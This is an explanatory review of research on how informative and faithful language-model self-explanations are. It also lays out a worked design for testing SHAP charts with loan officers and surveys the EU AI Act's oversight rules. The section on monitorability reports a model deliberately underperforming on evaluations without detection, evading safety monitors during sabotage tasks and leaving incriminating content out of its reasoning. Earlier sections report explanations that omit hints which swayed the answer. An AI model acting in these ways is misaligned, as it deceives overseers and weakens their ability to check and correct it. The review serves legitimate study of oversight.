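In an invented example, a traveller asks a model whether she may take a kitchen knife into a plane's cabin. The model answers "no" and explains that sharp objects are not allowed in the cabin.

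| Follow-up question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can I carry scissors in the cabin? | No | No |
| Can I carry razors in the cabin? | No | No |
| Can I carry darts in the cabin? | No | Yes |
| Can I carry water in the cabin? | None | No |

The explanation implies an answer to each of the first three questions, and two of those answers are right, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. One of the paper's similarity measures divides the number of words two questions share by the number of different words they contain together, ignoring common words such as "can" and "the". Any two of the first three questions have four different words between them and share two, "carry" and "cabin", so their similarity is 0.5. The explanation's generality is also 0.5.

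Suppose instead the model had explained that airlines ban anything that could injure someone. That would also answer "May passengers bring fireworks?" and "Is petrol allowed on board?", which share no words with each other or with the question about scissors, so generality across the three questions is 1. But if the model says that fireworks and petrol are allowed, precision is only 0.33, and the traveller has learned a broader rule that is wrong more often.

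The question about water falls outside the scope of the first explanation, so neither score includes it. A traveller might still infer from the explanation that water is fine because it isn't sharp, and her mistake would not affect the precision score. The readers in the study were also unusually careful. They had to pass a test first and were told to infer an answer only if the explanation implied one. The scores are therefore a better measure of how informative an explanation is than of how ordinary users interpret it.

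Even these readers often disagreed about what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans to answer which lives longer. Some readers thought it also showed how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks, because the model would compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't predict that answer, because the explanation didn't give those animals' lifespans. Agreement on the factual questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

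In the original results, now mainly of historical interest, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84% on yes-or-no factual questions. Precision was 85% to 93% on a task of choosing the reply people would prefer, but on that task GPT-4 read the explanations, including its own. GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks. Reasoning written before the answer had no clear advantage over justifications written after it.

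Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation (correlations of about 0.01 and 0.02). Each explanation's precision was measured with only a few follow-up questions, and the resulting noise would hide a modest relationship. Still, the result does not support the idea that training models to write explanations people like will make those explanations more informative about the model.

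### Do self-explanations improve predictions?

A precision of 80% may sound impressive, but a reader might have predicted many of those answers without an explanation. Most travellers would guess that a model forbids scissors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much the explanation adds:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

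If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third of the possible improvement.

One study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most of the tasks used tables of real data. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other language models would then predict its judgement of a patient who differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by 4 to 11 percentage points in absolute terms and 11% to 37% in normalised terms.

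The researchers also tested whether the gain depends on a model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

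Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were consistently better than another model's, and they interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other model's explanations achieved about 90% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned didn't require self-knowledge. They may have mostly learned the ordinary reasons for thinking that a patient has heart disease.

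Despite the average gain, 6% to 15% of explanations from the ten models in one analysis were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to have the car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, despite that principle. The average gain on dilemmas of this kind was only 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

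*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports no such benefit for explanations of odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. For example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A useful explanation would let a reader predict that renaming the inputs would affect the answer. The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain such behaviours, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict the effect of particular changes to the prompt. These five models predicted no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

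Training the Qwen models on the results of such experiments produced more specific explanations, but many were wrong. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Tools that put a model's internal activity into words didn't improve predictions. Their output usually mentioned the feature and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

The two studies probably reached different results because their explanations had to account for different kinds of input. The first study describes each patient with a short list of features, so an explanation that names the important ones is directly relevant to what happens when one or two change. The second uses long conversations, where the cause of a behaviour may be a detail that the explanation never mentions. Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviours because they were unexpected, so their result may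 not extend to ordinary answers.

In both studies the readers were language models. Hong and Roth (2026) tested 28 people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. The accuracy gain is about 14 extra correct predictions in 700, which could well be due to chance or to having a second look.

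Two language models doing the same task improved by about 15 and 30 percentage points on average. Some of the improvement may come from more guessing, because the models could decline to answer and the weaker one sometimes scored below 50% without explanations. On the items that people also judged, a model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so these gains are a poor guide to what people would learn.

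Participants' comments suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. One participant noticed that an explanation didn't cover a changed condition and wrote that they were unsure what the model would do. Others drew conclusions anyway. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this example to illustrate explanations that persuade readers without giving them the information they need.

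### Planted hints

Another way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint towards one answer, and check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that models rarely mentioned the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length do not always mention the hints they use. *Lie to Me* found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the only hints it tested were answers suggested by a user.

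Karvonen and colleagues include a recent version, in which the Qwen models answered without prior reasoning and then explained why. In one set of questions, the hint was a user's opinion on who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In another, the hint pointed to an answer in a multiple-choice exam, for example with a tick beside it. They also recorded how often a model credited a hint that had not changed its answer.

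| Model | Hint | Credited when it mattered | Credited when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 1% | 1% |
| | Exam hint | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 0% | 0% |
| | Exam hint | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training on explanations | User's opinion | 61% | 31% |
| | Exam hint | 70% | 29% |

How informative an explanation is depends on both columns. The hint made a difference in half of the test cases. Before training, if the larger model credits an exam hint, the probability that the hint mattered rises from 50% to 93%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 39%. An omission is therefore weak evidence that the hint didn't matter, and a reader who assumes that an explanation lists every influence will often be wrong. After training, the probability is 71% when the model credits the hint and 30% when it doesn't, so mentions are less informative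 than before and omissions somewhat more.

Counting only how often explanations mention a hint can mislead. When the researchers asked Claude Opus to explain the Qwen models' verdicts on the disputes, it credited the user's opinion every time, whether or not the opinion had affected the verdict. Its explanations would have scored perfectly on mentions, but readers couldn't have used them to tell which verdicts the opinion had changed.

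Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests will stop working because better models no longer fall for the hints. The larger Qwen model still fell for enough of them to be tested. But passing a hint test would show only that a model reports one kind of influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, for instance by asking opposite questions. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time, its arguments probably did not lead to its answers. Reasoning models were more faithful in that study, but not entirely.

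### When the written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers also read chain-of-thought reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and monitorability is how well this works. A model can be hard to monitor even if everything it writes is accurate, because it may leave out the factor that matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

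According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and the company's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The findings don't establish that Astra's reasoning is less informative about its everyday answers. They do give readers less reason to infer that a model has no suspicious motive when its reasoning mentions none, because the better a model can control what it writes, the more easily it can leave such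 a motive out. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading the reasoning.

A change in how models compute could reduce the information further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts it interviewed didn't necessarily think this had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. They feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps.

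### What readers do with written explanations

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

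A second experiment compared nine-word statements of confidence with longer explanations, whose median length was 64 to 115 words depending on the model. People were more confident after reading the longer explanations, but their estimates distinguished right from wrong answers no better (0.54, against 0.57 for the short statements). Both scores were low partly because the researchers assigned the phrases "I am sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" regardless of the model's real confidence, which misled readers who relied on them.

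When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses in the same data whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates tracked correctness better. Readers could evidently interpret "I am not sure". The ordinary explanations were uninformative because they left out information contained in the models' own probabilities. However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate with the matched wording, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer.

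Later studies examine whether people accept the answer. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' own experiment, 125 high-school graduates each judged eight answers to difficult science and maths problems, half of them wrong. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, but other models wrote the summaries and justifications. The paper reports accuracy and the share of right answers accepted, which together imply the share of wrong answers accepted.

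| Participants saw the answer and | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| a justification | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| the full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The abstract describes reasoning traces and justifications as "persuasive but not informative" and says that only arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the table, however, people who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only about two points more of the wrong ones, and they were as accurate as people who saw arguments on both sides. The two-sided format was the only one with which people accepted clearly fewer wrong answers. But with about 200 judgements per group, chance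 alone could produce differences in accuracy of this size.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. If the explanations revealed the model's conclusion, participants could have improved by adopting it, so the result doesn't establish that they learned from the reasons.

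The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with a single error inserted into some of the examples. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also marked correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they trusted the reasoning highly but were not very willing to check it. Real errors may be harder to find than these, because the researchers confined each one to a single identifiable place.

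## How to test informativeness and interpretation in one study

Suppose a bank's loan officers use an AI tool that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and recommends approval or refusal. Beside the recommendation, a SHAP chart shows how far each feature moved the estimate from the average. The bank wants to know whether the chart helps and, if it doesn't, whether to replace it or explain it better. One study can answer both questions. (The bank and its figures are invented.)

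### What the chart could add

A loan officer wants to know whether an applicant will repay, so repayment is the main target. The chart describes the model, so the study also needs the model's behaviour as a second target. A refused applicant who wants to improve her chances has a different question, which would need a separate study.

Before recruiting anyone, the bank estimates what a perfect reader could gain. It runs the tool on loans that it made before it had the tool, and compares the recommendations with what happened. The tool turns out to mark people down for having a new bank account, which is often a mistake if they have just moved from abroad. In 25% of cases account age has the longest bar in the chart, and there the recommendation is right only 40% of the time. In the rest it is right 80% of the time. Someone who always follows the tool is right in

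0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.70

of cases. A perfect reader who also knows which bar is longest does the opposite of the recommendation when that bar is account age:

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.75

The longest bar is therefore worth five percentage points. The application file also states the account's age, so a perfect reader of the whole file wouldn't need the chart. An officer may still need it to see how heavily the tool relied on the account's age. A real bank would probably count money instead of correct decisions, because a default costs more than a lost customer.

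Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly point out in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl. The bank's estimate may therefore be inaccurate for the kinds of people it used to refuse. The bank could limit the study to applicants like those it has lent to, or lend to a few borderline applicants at random and see whether they repay.

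### A pilot without the chart

In the pilot, a few dozen officers decide on past applications with the file and the recommendation but no chart. If they already overrule the tool for most newcomers, the chart can't improve their decisions much, however well they read it. The bank can check this by estimating how much the chart would help a rational agent who already knows the officers' decisions.

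The researchers can also use the baseline accuracy from the pilot to calculate the sample size. After the pilot, they can show some of the officers the chart and ask them to explain it aloud. If several officers draw the same wrong conclusion, the main study should include a question about it.

### Questions with and without an answer in the chart

One applicant has an estimated repayment probability of 62%, compared with an average of 74%. Her chart shows −9 for existing debts, −6 for account age and +3 for income.

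| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Which factor pulls her estimate down most, compared with the average? | Existing debts | The officer misread the bars |
| Does her income push the estimate up or down? | Up | The officer misread the signs |
| Would the estimate rise if she had half as much debt? | Cannot tell | The officer took an attribution for the effect of a change |
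| Are debts the most important factor for most applicants? | Cannot tell | The officer generalised from one case |
| Would paying off her debts make her more likely to repay this loan? | Cannot tell | The officer took a fact about the model for a fact about the world |

For each question, officers can answer "cannot tell from this chart" and are asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Stumpf and colleagues also recommend a confidence rating for each item, and they advise analysing questions individually because some are harder than others. An average score of 60% could mean that officers made scattered mistakes. It could also mean that they all read the bars correctly but wrongly concluded that debts were the top factor for everyone and that half the debt would mean a higher estimate. The bank would have to respond differently in each case.

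The questions should come after the decisions and concern new applicants. If they came first, they would alert officers to the chart's limits, and the decisions would no longer show how officers use the chart unprompted.

### Five groups

The researchers randomly assign officers to five groups, which all see the same pool of past applications:

- **No AI:** the application file alone.
- **Output only:** the file, the estimate and the recommendation.
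- **Chart:** the same, plus the SHAP chart.
- **Chart with scope:** the same, plus a short statement of what the chart can't show.
- **Placebo:** the output, plus the chart of a different applicant with nearly the same estimate.

A placebo chart looks genuine because its bars still add up to roughly the right total, but it contains no information about the applicant beyond the output. All the applications are old, so a misleading chart can't harm an applicant, but the researchers should still tell officers about the swap when the study ends.

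| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Output only against no AI | The effect of the tool's output |
| Chart against output only | The total effect of showing the chart |
| Placebo against output only | The effect of showing any such chart, whatever its content |
| Chart against placebo | The effect of the right content in place of the wrong content |
| Chart with scope against chart | The effect of stating the limits |

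The bank needs a placebo group to rule out that its chart works by making officers follow a mostly accurate AI more often, as random heatmaps did in a task with fake hotel reviews. But officers who believe a placebo chart may decide worse than officers who see no chart, so if the real chart beats the placebo, the bank should check whether the placebo group also did worse than the output-only group. The scope statement adds reading time as well as information, so officers who see the chart without the statement should get a neutral text of similar length.

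### How many participants

Suppose half the officers who see the chart alone recognise that it can't settle the question about halving the debt, and the bank hopes that the scope statement will raise this to 65%. With one answer per person, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 167 people per group. If the researchers plan four comparisons and divide the 5% among them, they need about 237.

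Better decisions are harder to detect, because even a perfect reader gains only five points from the chart. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 answers per group. Each officer can decide on several applications, but those answers won't be independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, then 20 answers are worth

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 6.9

independent ones, and each group needs about 180 officers.

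The bank can improve the test by naming in advance the cases where the chart should change the decision. On average, five of each officer's 20 applications have account age as the longest bar. On those five, an officer who read the chart perfectly would be right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for one who followed the tool. If every officer used the chart perfectly, about 27 officers per group would be enough to detect the difference. If only half did, the study would need about 108 per group. The other 15 applications still matter because the chart might lead officers to overrule good recommendations.

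### Pay and attention

Participants may ignore a chart because reading it isn't worth their time. If researchers pay ten cents for each correct decision, over 20 applications someone who always follows the tool earns $1.40 on average, and someone who reads the chart perfectly earns $1.50. In the second fraud study, SHAP charts added about 15 seconds to each decision. At that rate, a participant would work five extra minutes to earn ten cents more, and researchers would learn little about the chart from a null result.

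Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described how pay was broken down, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus, and most of the others mentioned only base pay. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount they paid. One study gave bonuses to the two people who made the most virtual money, which can reward gambling. Kaur and colleagues want researchers to choose incentives that suit the study's aim and to publish their reasons, and they provide a template for doing so.

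In the bank example, participants' payments should match the bank's real stakes. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, a wrong approval should cost the participant four times what a correct one pays, and the instructions should state this. Larger bonuses can make participants more careful than a loan officer with a daily quota, in which case the study would show what officers can learn from the chart, which may be more than they usually learn.

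Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that users decide whether an explanation is worth reading by asking whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. They predict that some users will skip text labelled "limitations" because it makes them anxious, and that others will skip explanations because they think they already know how the system works. This is a position paper without new data, but the first prediction matters for the scope statement, which can't help users who skip it.

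The researchers can put the chart behind a button and record who opens it. They should compare all officers who had the button with all who didn't, rather than officers who opened the chart with those who didn't, because those who opened it may be more diligent. If 40% of the officers with the button open the chart and gain ten points from it, that group's average rises by four points. Dividing four by 0.40 gives the ten-point gain for those who opened the chart, provided the button had no effect on those who didn't.

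### Testing again without the chart

Two weeks later, the officers decide on new applications without the tool or the chart. They also predict what the tool would recommend for several applicants, including some whose debts or account age the researchers have changed. These tasks show what officers came to believe about the tool and about borrowers. In Spitzer and colleagues' architecture experiment, wrong explanations left people worse at the task on their own. A bank could miss such harm if it tested officers only while they were using the tool.

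Some officers won't return. If a quarter drop out, each group needs to start with 223 officers to end with 167. The researchers should report return rates for each group, because a frustrating chart could lead its weakest readers to quit, which would raise the group's average score.

### Matching results to faults

Each pattern of results points to a different fault and remedy.

| Results | Likely fault | Remedy |
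|---|---|---|
| A perfect reader would gain almost nothing beyond the output and what officers already do | Low potential value | Show different information, or drop the chart |
| A perfect reader would gain, but officers get the answerable questions wrong | Misreading of shown content | Change the labels or layout, or train officers with worked examples |
| Officers get the answerable questions right but confidently answer the unanswerable ones | Out-of-scope inference | State the limit, and supply an explanation that answers the question |
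| Officers get both sets right but decide as if they had only the output | Correct reading without use | Find out what stops them, such as time pressure, weak incentives or not knowing when to overrule the tool |
| Answers match the chart but not the model, and decisions get worse where the two differ | Correct use of a wrong explanation | Repair or replace the explanation method |
| Few officers open the chart | Lack of attention | Show it only when it could change the decision, or make the reason to read it clear |

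To detect a wrong explanation, the researchers have to score each answer twice, once against the chart and once against the model. Suppose a software error reverses the sign for income on the chart. An officer who says that income lowered the estimate has read the chart correctly but learned something false, and more training would only make her more certain of it. The researchers can use the placebo group to check the scoring, because careful readers in that group should often give answers that match the chart but not the model.

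An officer may also be right not to act on the chart. If debts have the longest bar and the recommendation is usually right in such cases, the chart gives her no reason to change her mind. The researchers should diagnose "correct reading without use" only from applications where the chart would change a perfect reader's decision. If several faults occur together, the bank should fix the explanation's content first, since teaching people to read a wrong or uninformative chart wastes their time.

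### The Dagstuhl proposals

Studies would be easier to compare if they used common designs. According to one talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations. The participants recommended checking an explanation's fidelity and stability before testing it on people, and comparing how well users think they understand a system with how well they actually understand it.

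They also sketched three studies. In one, an AI labels 20 tumour images, three of them incorrectly, and medical experts correct the labels with or without explanations. In another, applicants, hiring managers and watchdogs judge the fairness of a hiring tool, with online workers standing in for applicants if real ones are hard to recruit. In the third, which is closest to the bank's study, nurses choose which patient gets the only free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI's ranking. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees a counterfactual, and a third also sees an attribution. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and the researchers report results separately for its right and wrong recommendations to show whether an explanation improves judgement or only increases agreement with the AI.

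None of the three designs includes a placebo or questions that the explanation can't answer, although the report lists knowing an explanation's limits as part of explanation quality. The nurses' study ends with an optional task in which they predict the AI's ranking with the explanation still on screen. An attribution can reveal the ranking, so a high score wouldn't prove that the nurses understood the model. Three wrong labels are too few to support general conclusions about errors, even with hundreds of participants, because the result would depend on those particular images. Drawing each person's cases from a larger pool would solve that.

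### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to risk and treats credit assessment as high-risk. Its duties are split between the provider, which develops the tool, and the deployer, which here is the bank. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 13* requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", "correctly interpret" its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental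 rights.

| Article | Evidence that a study could supply |
|---|---|
| 13 | Officers who have only the provider's instructions answer questions about what the output means and when it is unreliable |
| 14 | Officers recognise what the output and chart can't show, follow few wrong recommendations, and overrule the tool when they have good reason |
| 86 | Refused applicants can state what part the tool played and why the bank refused them, and can spot an error planted in a sample file |

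No article specifies a test, a sample size or a pass mark. Article 13 requires providers to state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but has no equivalent requirement for how well people interpret the output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, so a few misreadings in a study wouldn't prove a breach. Good scores wouldn't prove compliance with the article's other requirements. A SHAP chart may not satisfy Article 86, because it describes the model's estimate and not how the bank used that estimate.

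The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. The two articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI covered by Annex I, which concerns products under EU safety law.

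Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, because its chapter is not among those postponed. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the section with the rules for classifying them doesn't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so a bank might argue that the right has no effect before then. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may do for fully automated decisions.

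Existing explanations may not meet the GDPR's requirements. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of a credit decision and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied. How well an explanation seemed to comply depended largely on whether it would help people exercise their rights. That is a reason to test whether applicants can use an explanation to find and contest an error, as well as whether they find it clear.

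Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests of compliance with Article 14 to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might ask whether overseers have had training on the system's limits. It is cheap, but an officer can attend the training and still misread the charts. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they need expertise that small firms lack, and their results may not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. They warn that, without concrete standards, firms could present almost any arrangement as compliant.

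They also leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether to repeat them after a system update or a change of staff. If the bank's provider retrains the tool so that it no longer underrates newcomers, officers who learned to overrule it whenever account age has the longest bar will start rejecting good advice.
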